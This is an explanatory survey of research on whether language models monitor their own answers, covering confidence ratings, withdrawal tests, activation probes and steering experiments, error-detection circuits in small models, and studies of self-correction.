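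Cacioli sorted the results into three profiles. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers in each of the five groups, even though nearly all its answers were right in four of those groups. Eight models were selective, with a difference of at least 15 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at 39.4 points. The other six models fell in between.

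Cacioli claims that the ranking by monitoring was nearly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy, but the reported correlation between accuracy and the difference in withdrawal rates is weak and slightly positive (.16), which suggests that monitoring and accuracy are roughly unrelated. Some models did rank very differently on the two measures. GLM-5 came first in accuracy and ninth in monitoring, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came thirteenth in accuracy and second in monitoring.

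The reversal has also lost its outside support. The battery cites *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which had found that ranking four other models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by monitoring. In the July 2026 version, Cacioli withdraws that finding because the marking program had missed many correct answers, including 53% of one model's. It failed to recognise correct answers inside longer sentences, which penalised wordy models. After a correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and monitoring was −0.80 on one set of questions and zero on the other.

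Some of the battery's scores also depend on very few errors. Sonnet's largest difference, 93 points, was on the 88 items about executive function. It got 97.7% of those right, so it made two errors, and its score is consistent with withdrawing both errors and 6 of its 86 right answers. If the overall score is a plain average of the five groups, keeping one of those errors would have cut Sonnet's overall score from 39.4 to about 29.4 points and dropped it from first place to third or fourth. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on these items, so its rate of withdrawing errors is undefined. The problem gets worse as models improve, because measuring monitoring well requires many errors.

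The profiles are also fragile. Cacioli describes the thresholds of 95%, 10% and 15 points as conventions, and moving them by 5 points reclassifies 9 or 10 of the 20 models. GLM-5, the most accurate model in the ranking, missed the selective group by 0.4 points. Each model answered each item only once, so nobody knows how much its profile would change on a second run.

A model may also tend to keep or withdraw answers largely regardless of whether they are right. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) applies a check from personality testing, where psychologists look for patterned or careless responding before they interpret a score. A reanalysis of the battery's data found four models whose decisions to keep an answer carried little usable information. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, withdrew 37% of its correct answers while also betting that they were right, so its withdrawals can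 hardly be simple reports of doubt. Among the other 16 models, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged only .18, though it was statistically significant in 14 of them. One person wrote all three of these papers, and an independent replication would add more than another analysis of the same data.

### Judging afterwards and choosing beforehand

The battery's sixth group, of 72 items, tested regulation before the answer by letting a model answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. Across the 20 models, the rate of answering directly correlated only weakly (r = .17) with the difference in withdrawal rates from the other groups. Cacioli takes this and some contrasting cases as a sign that judging an answer afterwards and regulating beforehand can vary separately. Sonnet had the best withdrawal score but answered 98.6% of these items directly, while Gemma 27B asked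 for a hint or declined far more often and had a low withdrawal score.

With 20 models, the correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −.29 to .57, so it rules out little. There is also a problem with the comparison itself. The rate of answering directly does not show whether a model sought help on the items it would otherwise have got wrong. A right answer earned full credit without a hint and half with one, and declining earned a quarter, so it paid to answer directly whenever the chance of success was above one half. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit. It may have had almost no items on which a hint was worth the cost, in which case answering directly was good regulation. (A later section covers experiments that test abstention and delegation more directly.)

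### Whether stronger reasoning helps

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This usually improves their accuracy, but it may worsen their monitoring, even though the chain gives them more to check. Sha, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, found evidence of this in five experiments on 17 models. According to Liu and colleagues, long chains of reasoning raised performance but made it harder for models to assess their answers. Training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones also lowered metacognitive sensitivity. All the tasks involved manipulating digits, so the trade-off may not hold elsewhere.

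On the battery, the reasoning version of Qwen 80B ranked fourth in accuracy, with a withdrawal difference of 1.5 points, while the ordinary version ranked twelfth, with a difference of 29.5 points. Among DeepSeek's models, V3.2 without extended reasoning kept 97.8% of its answers on the metacognition items, whereas the reasoning model R1 withdrew almost all of its answers. Training for reasoning seems to have made Qwen more likely to keep its answers and DeepSeek more likely to withdraw them, and neither reasoning model was selective.

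Other studies found that reasoning had little or no effect. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Barkan and others in which reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting whether they would succeed. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reasoning and ordinary models differed only slightly in the quality of their confidence estimates on short factual questions, and suggests that this is because such questions need too little reasoning. Larger models are not reliably better either. On the battery's metacognition items, the withdrawal difference rose with size in the GPT-5.4 family, fell in Qwen and stayed flat in Gemma.

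Even a real drop in sensitivity does not necessarily mean that reasoning damages monitoring. If Model B reasoned for longer, it might correct 20 of the 24 errors that it used to withdraw. It would then withdraw only 4 of its 10 remaining errors, so its withdrawal rate for errors would fall from 80% to 40%. The rate would fall because the model had stopped making most of the errors it was best at recognising, even though its ability to recognise each kind of error had not changed. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare how models with and without reasoning judge the same wrong answers.

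### Different scores from the same signal

The clearest evidence that monitoring and task skill can vary independently comes from changing a single model's temperature, which controls how often it picks less probable tokens. Cacioli ran four small open models on factual questions at several temperatures, for 224,000 trials, and measured how much information an answer's average token log-probability carried about whether the answer was right. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, accuracy fell in all four models, but this measure hardly changed in three of them. Gemma-2 was the most accurate model on one set of questions, at 63%, but its log-probabilities carried only half as much information about correctness as those of Llama-3-Base, which was right 48% of the time.

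So monitoring can be measured separately from task skill. But the "monitor" in this experiment was the probability that the model gave to its own answer, which is the same signal that produced the answer. The monitoring and task scores diverged without any separate evaluation of the answer, because that probability predicts correctness better in some models than in others.

Controlling for difficulty is not enough to show that a model monitors its performance separately from doing the task. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model was more confident in its correct answers even after adjusting for the strength of the evidence in each case, how much information was missing and the format of the prompt. The AUROC was about 0.87, although the model made few errors. This suggests that the model's confidence did not only reflect how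 hard the experimenters had made each case, but it could still be a first-order readout. In the dots task, the reading varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus is equally strong, so confidence based on that reading alone will track correctness.

Scores like these cannot establish that monitoring uses a separate signal or mechanism. Establishing that requires the tests from the first section, which compare verdicts on equally probable answers or intervene inside the model.

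## Signals inside language models that assess a finished answer

A user can ask a language model whether the answer it just gave is true. The reply is evidence of a separate signal only if combining it with the probability the model assigned to the answer predicts correctness better than that probability alone.

### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model produce an answer, then put that answer into a prompt that asked whether it was true or false. They recorded the probability that the model gave to "True", which they called P(True). They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion weights on tasks that included trivia, arithmetic, word problems and short computer programs.

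P(True) distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models. Worked examples in the prompt helped, mainly by improving calibration rather than sensitivity. The models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, which made the task harder. They judged an answer more accurately when the prompt also listed other answers they had given to the same question. The list gives information about the model's first-order signal, since the model probably assigns a high probability to an answer that matches most of the others. This signal may therefore be one source of the judgement.

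A model could also have done fairly well on this test by merely reporting its original probability, so the two must be compared to find out whether the verdict adds anything. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, made this comparison with five small open models and two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge, which consists of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Phalod computed how probable each option was as a continuation of the question and took the best-scoring option as the model's answer, rather than having the model write one. Phalod then prompted the same model to judge whether this answer was correct.

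There are two common ways to score an option that has n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

summed score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

averaged score = summed score / n

For example, an option with three tokens of probability 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a total probability of 0.36, but an average of about 0.71 per token. Averaging removes the advantage that summing gives short options. Phalod chose answers by their averaged scores, and converted each kind of score into shares across the options to use as confidence ratings. The table gives the sensitivity (AUROC) of each rating and of the model's own verdict.

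| Model | ARC: averaged score | ARC: verdict | ARC: summed score | TruthfulQA: averaged score | TruthfulQA: verdict | TruthfulQA: summed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | .555 | .886 | .753 | .593 | .667 | .742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | .557 | .765 | .693 | .611 | .548 | .634 |
| Phi-2 | .547 | .759 | .693 | .590 | .608 | .659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | .484 | .525 | .537 | .562 | .363 | .503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | .511 | .463 | .533 | .614 | .494 | .578 |

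On ARC-Challenge, the verdict was far more sensitive than the averaged score in three of the five models. If a user of Qwen-7B can accept errors in 10% of the answers they keep, they could keep less than 1% of the answers using the averaged score, 33% using the summed score and 46% using the verdict. The other two models got only about 28% of these questions right, little better than guessing among four options, so they probably lacked the knowledge needed to check their answers.

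The verdict was much less useful on TruthfulQA, where the summed score did better in all five models. TinyLlama's score of .363 means that it usually gave its wrong answers more support than its right ones. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as Qwen-1.5B scored .548 with the standard question and .620 with one that described the task as an audit. Phalod suggests that a model may detect fragile reasoning but miss a fluent false answer, though he offers this as an interpretation because the two tests differ in several ways. Such a failure would be expected if the misconception that produced an answer is still present when the model checks it.

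Qwen-7B's result on ARC-Challenge meets a weak version of the test for a separate signal. The averaged score hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so the verdict must have depended on something else, but some of that information was already available in the summed score. The comparison with the summed score is inexact because that score was used to pick its own set of answers. Also, because a scoring rule chose the answers, some of the errors may be ones that the model would not have made if it had written the answer itself, and these are probably easier to catch.

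### A confidence signal just after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked inside a model for the source of such judgements. They mainly used Google's open model Gemma 3 27B and TriviaQA, a large set of factual questions. They showed the model a question and the short answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break, then asked it to place the answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The ratings distinguished correct from incorrect answers moderately well, with an AUROC of .71.

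The model might compute its confidence only at the end of the prompt, when it has to state a rating. Or it might assess the answer automatically, store the result and retrieve it when it has to give a rating. The activation at the line break between the answer and the instruction can help distinguish these possibilities. It can depend on the question and the answer, but not on the instruction, which comes later. If it contains a confidence signal, the model computed that signal before any request for a rating.

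The first experiment used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to an activation. To find the direction, the researchers took 25 answers with very high ratings and 25 with very low ones, averaged the activations in each group, and subtracted one average from the other. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference between the groups reflected confidence rather than correctness. Adding this direction at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering also worked at the last position before the rating, where the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

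The model may not normally use a direction that can push its ratings up or down. The researchers therefore replaced the tokens of 200 answers that the model had rated highly with an average over other answers, which removed the information about what each answer was. The model's ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break, in a single layer, recovered up to 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

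They also swapped line-break activations between questions. A confident answer got a lower rating when it received the activation from a doubtful one, and the opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between two confident answers or two doubtful ones had no such effect, so it is unlikely that the ratings changed only because the activation carried the content of another answer.

Finally, they traced the signal's route by preventing some positions from drawing on others, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Cutting the final position off from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, so the model was not working out its confidence from scratch at that point. Cutting the final position off from the line break changed about 21%. Cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20%, and had its effect in earlier layers. The signal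 seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and then to the rating. Blocking the last step had no effect with the original prompt, probably because the signal could travel through the hundred or more tokens between the line break and the final position.

The main pattern held for a second model (Qwen 2.5 7B), for mathematical and multiple-choice questions, and for Magistral Small, which reasons at length before it answers. In Magistral, however, erasing the line-break activation did not disrupt the ratings. Information about confidence was also spread across the reasoning, especially near the end, and the model could apparently use this information instead.

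### How far the signal is independent of answering

On a first-order account, the signal that produced the answer should also set the confidence. That signal could be at the position just before the answer, whose final activation determines the probabilities for the answer's first token. Steering, restoring and erasing activations at this position had no effect on the confidence rating, and neither did steering at the answer's first token. Steering at the last token did change ratings, but that token is part of the answer, so the researchers could not distinguish a confidence signal there from the answer's content.

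Log-probabilities support the same conclusion. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the token log-probabilities of each answer by their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and by the values for the first and last tokens. Together these measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Stated confidence therefore largely reflects something other than how probable the words were.

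The rating could still reflect how strongly the model supports the answer, because the probability of a particular wording can differ from the support for its meaning. Kadavath and colleagues point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" can be the same answer. A model that spreads its probability over several such wordings gives each a low probability, even if its total support for the fact is high. A rating based on that total would differ from all six measures and still be a first-order readout. A better comparison would measure how often the model gives an answer with the same meaning when it tries the question again. The 38% also comes from activations of 5,376 numbers each, which can carry far more information than the six measures.

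The interventions also are not full evidence of a separate mechanism. The answer was already in the text when the researchers changed the line-break activation, and no position can influence an earlier one, so the answer would have stayed the same whatever mechanism produced the rating. The null result just before the answer shows that the rating does not depend on that activation. But because the answer was already fixed, it does not show that answering can be damaged while monitoring stays intact. A stricter experiment would disable the components that compute the confidence signal and then test whether the model can still answer new questions. A 2025 study by Teplica and others, cited by Kumaran and colleagues, gives some reason to expect an overlap, because the same components contributed to a model's accuracy and to estimates of its uncertainty.

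### Verdicts and revisions on 7,227 questions

In their follow-up on error detection, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. In a second prompt, they showed the model each answer and asked for a one-letter verdict, Y or N, on whether it was correct. In a third, they showed it the answer and the verdict and asked for the correct answer. The model always chose its most probable token, so a second answer could not differ from the first by chance.

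Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its rejections were still informative, since more than four-fifths of the answers it rejected were wrong, compared with about a quarter of all its answers. It then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. About a third of the changes in each group produced the right answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

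The researchers then tested what predicts each of these outcomes. They trained probes on the activation at the line break, which comes before the request for a verdict. The last column of the table covers the 856 wrong answers that the model changed.

| Predictor (AUROC) | First answer is correct | Verdict, all answers | Verdict, wrong answers only | Changed answer is now correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
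| Log-probability | .76 | .67 | .53 | .52 |
| Stated confidence | .74 | .80 | .70 | .52 |
| Probe at the line break | – | .99 | .96 | .61 |

Stated confidence predicts the later verdict far better than log-probability does. The difference matters most among wrong answers, where log-probability is almost useless. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this rules out a first-order account. The pattern was less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B, where log-probability was the better predictor across all answers (.750 against .703), but stated confidence was better among the wrong ones (.655 against .534).

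Interventions showed that the signal at the line break is sufficient for much of Gemma's error detection but not necessary for it. When the researchers erased the content of the answer, the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell from a d′ of 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line-break activation in one layer brought it back to 0.89. However, erasing that activation alone made no difference, because the last token of the answer could supply the same information. In some middle layers, erasing both left performance worse than erasing only the last token.

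The researchers use the difference between recall and recognition to explain why an assessment could disagree with the answer. A person may fail to recall a name and still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Likewise, on the second-order account, a model produces an answer by retrieving a fact from its weights, and at the line break it can assess how well the completed answer fits the question. But the line break also gives the model another pass through its layers, in which it could continue retrieving. If the original process keeps running after the choice, as the post-decisional account proposes, the signal would also depart from the log-probability and sometimes contradict the answer. These experiments count against a pure readout, but they do not settle which of the other two accounts is right.

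### Truth or the model's own opinion

The table's first column, however, shows that stated confidence predicts whether the answer is correct no better than log-probability does (.74 against .76). Stated confidence does better only at predicting the model's later verdict on the answer. The confidence rating and the verdict respond to nearly the same question, so they could agree for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct. For instance, a familiar topic might make both more favorable.

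Several findings fit the view that the extra signal mostly reflects the model's opinion. The verdict probe's score correlated at .91 with the strength of the verdict but only .46 with actual correctness, partly because the researchers had trained the probe to predict verdicts. They also tested Gemma on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They singled out the "neither" cases because Gemma's verdicts varied there. Among the answers it endorsed in these cases, Gemma was more confident in the wrong ones than in the right ones (0.61 against 0.57).

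Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, tested the point more directly in two models with 3 billion weights each. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer in the text with the correct one, changing nothing else. The model's confidence rose in some cases, as it should, but in others it fell sharply, so the model was more confident in its own mistake than in the correct answer. The researchers used the cases where confidence fell to trace inflated confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Altering ten of them cut one model's calibration error on a set of factual questions from .57 to about .02. The model did not necessarily become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since calibration can improve without sensitivity improving.

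*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that P(True) and stated confidence are both higher, and calibration is worse, when the conversation presents an answer as the model's own rather than the user's. The paper attributes this to the model treating the fact that it gave an answer as a sign that it must have had good reason to. In the second-order model, a choice is indeed evidence that the chosen option is right, but the drop in calibration suggests that language models give this evidence too much weight.

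Still, Gemma's verdicts track correctness to some extent, and more than log-probability can explain. If a verdict were only a noisy readout of log-probability, an answer's correctness could predict the verdict only through its correlation with log-probability, so it should predict the verdict no better than log-probability does. In fact, correctness predicts the verdict much better, with an AUROC of .84 against .67 for log-probability. Among answers with similar log-probabilities, then, Gemma must reject wrong ones more often than right ones. The verdicts therefore pass the first section's test for a separate signal, at least with respect to the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

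On its own, Gemma's Y or N verdict separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about .65, below the .76 of log-probability, because the model marks so many of its wrong answers as correct. The verdict is more useful as an addition to log-probability than as a replacement for it.

Gemma's responses to another model's wrong answers give some idea of where the information it uses to assess an answer comes from. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions and presented them to Gemma as "the candidate's answer". Gemma rejected 69% of the plausible ones, 89% of the clearly wrong ones and 98% of those from an unrelated field, but only 41% of its own errors on the same set of questions. When it replaced one of GPT-4o's answers, the replacement was right at least 83% of the time. Gemma could evidently answer most of these questions correctly, and may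 have rejected the candidate's answer simply because it would have given a different one. That cannot explain why it rejected 41% of its own errors, since the answer under review was the one it had given. Rejecting those errors requires some information that did not decide its original answer.

### What the corrections add

If Gemma can replace a wrong answer with the correct one, it must have had access to some knowledge that its first answer did not reflect. Doubt alone would not supply that knowledge, nor would a signal that tracked only the model's opinion of itself. The rise from 75.5% to 79.2% therefore looks like good evidence that the model's assessment tracks whether its answers are correct.

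Reasoning could explain the rise more simply, since a few sentences of it can help a model retrieve a fact, with or without a verdict. The first prompt told the model not to reason, but its second answers often contained reasoning. Asking for an answer with reasoning, but leaving out the first answer and the verdict, could separate the two effects. Marking adds some uncertainty too. GPT-4o marked all the answers, and its marks agreed with exact text matching for 93.2% of the first answers but only 83.8% of the longer second ones. Harmless differences in wording may account for most of that gap, but the improvement is only 3.7 percentage points.

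Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe of the activation at the line break predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of .614. A combination of log-probability, stated confidence and verdict strength scored .475, no better than chance. So the activation appears to hold some information that the model's stated confidence and verdict do not convey about whether it can fix an error.

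The effect is small in Gemma's trivia answers, but it also appears elsewhere. The corresponding figure was .679 for Qwen 2.5 7B and .862 for Gemma on the sentence task. When probes for successful corrections were trained on one task, they performed near chance on the other (AUROCs of .547 and .477), so they probably don't detect a general sense of being able to do better. A probe for verdicts transferred well from the sentence task to trivia (.934) but poorly in the other direction (.587).

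The probe for corrections may also be detecting how well the model knows the topic. Suppose Gemma gets one question right in 9 of 20 attempts and another in none. A second attempt at the first question has a fair chance of success, however the model assessed its first answer. To test this possibility, Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and measured the share that were right. The probe still improved their predictions when they took this share into account. But those predictions already had an AUROC of .915 without the probe, so the analysis must have included many easy cases, such as right answers that the model kept, and not just the 856 changed errors where the explanation matters most.

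The researchers also note that the verdict probe and a probe for this share of right answers point in almost perpendicular directions, and infer that the error signal is not a proxy for the question's difficulty. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the numbers that make up an activation tend to vary together, so two probes can point in different directions and still give similar scores.

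### Information that is present but not used

In Gemma, probes could also predict the verdict from positions later in the prompt, after the line break. But when the researchers erased the answer and restored the activations at two of these positions, the model's error detection did not recover at all. A probe can evidently find information at positions where it does not affect the model's behavior.

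*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result on a larger scale. Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again, so their reasoning can contain several intermediate answers. The researchers split the reasoning of six open models at such words, used another model to label each intermediate answer as correct or incorrect, and trained probes to predict the labels from the activation at the end of each segment. The probes generally had AUROCs above .7 and good calibration on the kind of problem they were trained on. For a model with 8 billion weights, the AUROC was .84 on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems.

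To see whether this model made full use of the information, the researchers stopped its reasoning as soon as the probe rated an intermediate answer likely enough to be right, and took that answer as final. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% of the problems right, compared with 88.6% when it reasoned to the end. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. For a similar reduction in tokens, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% when using the probe. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use this information.

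Part of the probe's success may come from recognising easy problems. The 491 test problems yielded 3,380 intermediate answers, about seven each, and on an easy problem most of the seven are likely to be right. A probe that judged only the difficulty of the problem would therefore score well, and would also save tokens by stopping early on easy problems. Probes could predict correctness to some degree before the model had written the intermediate answer, when they could not have been assessing a finished answer. Their predictions improved most in the first tenth of each stretch and again in the last tenth. The late improvement is more likely to reflect a signal about the particular answer. To isolate that signal, one could test whether a probe can tell right from wrong answers to the same problem.

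Probes transferred unevenly between subjects. One trained on grade-school mathematics scored .80 on the harder MATH problems but only .56 on logic puzzles. Probes for a related model that wasn't trained in long reasoning did considerably worse than those for the reasoning model, which suggests that this training strengthens the signal.

It is also unclear that the models fail to use the information. Most of them had learned by imitating the long reasoning of another model, and nothing in the task rewarded them for being brief. A model might use its assessment to choose among its intermediate answers and still carry on writing out of habit. The experiment shows that the assessment does not fully control when the model stops. Finding out whether it affects anything else would take interventions like those on Gemma. (A later section covers how confidence guides abstention, the subject of *Causal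 Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026).)

A model's stated confidence can also fail to reflect information inside the model about whether its answer is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes have reached AUROCs of .6 to .8 on questions for which the model's stated confidence was close to chance. It also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction in a model's activations that tracks calibration is perpendicular to the one that tracks stated confidence. Inaccurate stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that a model has no information about its errors. But a successful probe provides only weak evidence that the model monitors its answers, because the probe learned from answers that someone else had marked, and the model may never use the information the probe finds.

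## Errors a model can correct but does not detect

A check that makes no use of what the solver knows will miss errors that the model itself would never have made. This is a drawback of independence, even though an independent check need not repeat the solver's mistakes. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found this kind of check in four small language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. The models could add 5 and 8, but often accepted a solution that gave the result as 16.

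### The same wrong number twice

The researchers gave each model short word problems with worked solutions. In one problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution works out the sum (5 + 8 = 13), then gives the answer (Jane has 13 apples). The text ends with "The above reasoning is", so the model's next word is a verdict such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers put a wrong number in the sum, the answer or both. They paired each faulty solution with a correct one and counted a success only if the model judged both correctly.

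| Model | Error in the sum only (16, then 13) | Error in the answer only (13, then 16) | Same error in both (16, then 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 90% | 89% | 41% |

All four models predicted the right sum for every equation in the test, but they usually failed to detect the error when the solution gave the same wrong number twice. Qwen-2.5-Math, a version specialised in mathematics, was the best of the four at detecting errors when the two numbers differed and the worst when they matched. On a test without repeated errors, it would have appeared to detect errors almost perfectly.

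To explain this, the researchers looked for the circuit behind the verdicts, meaning a small set of connections inside the model that is enough to reproduce them. The connections run between attention heads, which let one position in the text draw on earlier ones, and other components that process each position separately. One could test a connection by copying its activation from one run of the model into another, as in the Eiffel Tower example, but even the smallest of these models has about 85,000 connections at each position. The researchers therefore used a shortcut called edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each copy:

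change in verdict ≈ (z_faulty − z_correct) · g

Here z_faulty and z_correct are the activations when the model reads the faulty and the correct solution. The gradient g gives the rate at which the model's preference for "invalid" over "valid" changes with each number in the activation. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Scoring every connection takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find such rates.

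The researchers then added connections to the circuit, strongest first, until it reproduced 99% to 101% of the full model's preference for the right verdict. This took between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. They repeated the search for eight wordings of the problem and kept the connections that recurred. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this left 245 connections for errors in the sum and 53 for errors in the answer. The two sets shared 49 connections, so the model seems to detect both kinds of error in much the same way.

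Most of these connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. Several involved what the researchers call consistency heads, attention heads that compare the digits of the answer with the digits of the sum. One such head, in layer 12 of 28, strongly linked a digit of the answer to its counterpart in the sum only when the two were the same. If the sum is 16 and the answer is 13, the head links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. If both are incorrectly 16, it links both pairs of digits, just as it does when both are correctly 13.

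To test whether these heads matter, the researchers gave the model solutions with a repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from solutions where only the sum was wrong. The model then detected many more of the errors. But the researchers also multiplied the new patterns by 3.1, so the experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict, but not how much they contribute at their normal strength.

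### Checking before the sum is ready

The researchers used the same method to find the circuit for addition, comparing runs that ended in "5 + 8 =" with runs that ended in "3 + 9 =". In all four models, this circuit was mostly in the higher layers. Probes trained to read the correct sum from the activations also succeeded fully only in those layers. The models therefore seem to compare the digits before they finish working out the sum.

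The order matters because a comparison in layer 12 cannot use a sum that first appears in layer 22, even if the comparison comes later in the text. A model could get around this by writing out its calculation, because the written number would enter again at the first layer. But these models had to give their verdict in one word.

To supply the missing connection, the researchers took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's layer 22 activation at the first digit of the stated sum and added it to the layer 1 activation at the second digit. The model's success rate on repeated errors rose from 12% to about 93%. A general tendency to say "invalid" cannot explain the rise, since the model also had to accept the correct solution in each pair. Performance on errors in the sum alone did not fall much. The method also worked well in Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3, but produced only a modest gain in Llama.

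The copied activation probably contained the model's prediction of the second digit. All the sums were between 10 and 19, so the first digit was always 1, and by layer 22 the model would be close to predicting what comes next. It would therefore have had its prediction of 3 available as it read the 6.

Timing does not fully explain the differences between the models. Probes could read the sum from the middle layers of both Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5-Math with moderate accuracy. Phi-3 detected the most repeated errors, as expected, but Qwen-2.5-Math detected the fewest. Having the sum available in time may not help if nothing compares it with the number in the text.

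### How far the result generalises

The study comes close to showing that monitoring has a separate mechanism. Addition and checking depend largely on different layers, and changing a few heads changes the verdict. To show this fully, the study would also need to show that the models can still add after the change. The circuits may also be incomplete, because the method used to find them only approximates the effect of each connection.

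The check also uses a different signal from the addition, namely whether two written numbers agree. This signal helps when a model copies a number wrongly, but it cannot reveal an error that the solution repeats consistently. In the second-order model's terms, a confidence variable can be independent of the decision variable and still be a poor guide to the truth.

Connecting the check to the sum in effect replaces digit matching with solving the problem again, so it would not help a model that believed 5 + 8 = 16. The experiment shows that a model can miss errors it would have avoided, but it doesn't show how many of a model's own errors are of this kind, because the researchers planted all the errors.

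The four models are also very small, and the task was limited to adding two single digits in fixed sentences. A larger model might work out such an easy sum in its early layers, in time for the check, though it could have the same problem with harder calculations. Digit matching is unlikely to be how models check answers in general. For example, Gemma computes a confidence signal after answering a trivia question, and this signal helps it reject wrong answers even though there is no second number to compare.

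### Finding mistakes and fixing them

Before anyone had studied these circuits, experiments on models' behaviour had suggested that models had trouble detecting their errors. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

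When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without this help, it fell to 74.7% after two rounds. The model could evidently fix some of its errors, but without help it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. This is close to regulation without monitoring, since the model changed answers when asked to review them, but its changes did not depend enough on whether the answers were wrong.

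The wording of the request may have caused part of the decline. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 88% when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 91% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. With 200 questions per test, the gap between the prompts is only six questions. Still, none of the prompts the researchers tried improved accuracy.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues separated error detection from correction more directly in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of task, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. The mistakes were clear enough that human annotators almost always agreed on where they were. Yet GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the first mistake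 or reported that there was none in only 53% of cases. PaLM 2 did so in at most 25%.

The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of each mistake. The model went back to the faulty step, generated up to eight alternatives, and continued from one that differed from the original. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the model went back to a random step. Going back to the faulty step also changed up to 11% of the answers that had been right despite a mistake in the reasoning into wrong ones.

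PaLM 2 could often produce a better step, but these results don't show that it understood what was wrong with the old one, because the procedure told it where to try again and ruled out the original step. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested models on students' solutions and concludes that they struggle to locate the error even when they can see a reference solution.

### Planted errors and natural ones

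A model that leaves an error in its answer may lack the knowledge to correct it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the reply / success rate with the error in the user's message)

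For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is in the user's message, but only 28% when it is in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 models not trained in long reasoning was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial ones like 1 + 1 = 3 to faults in long mathematical solutions.

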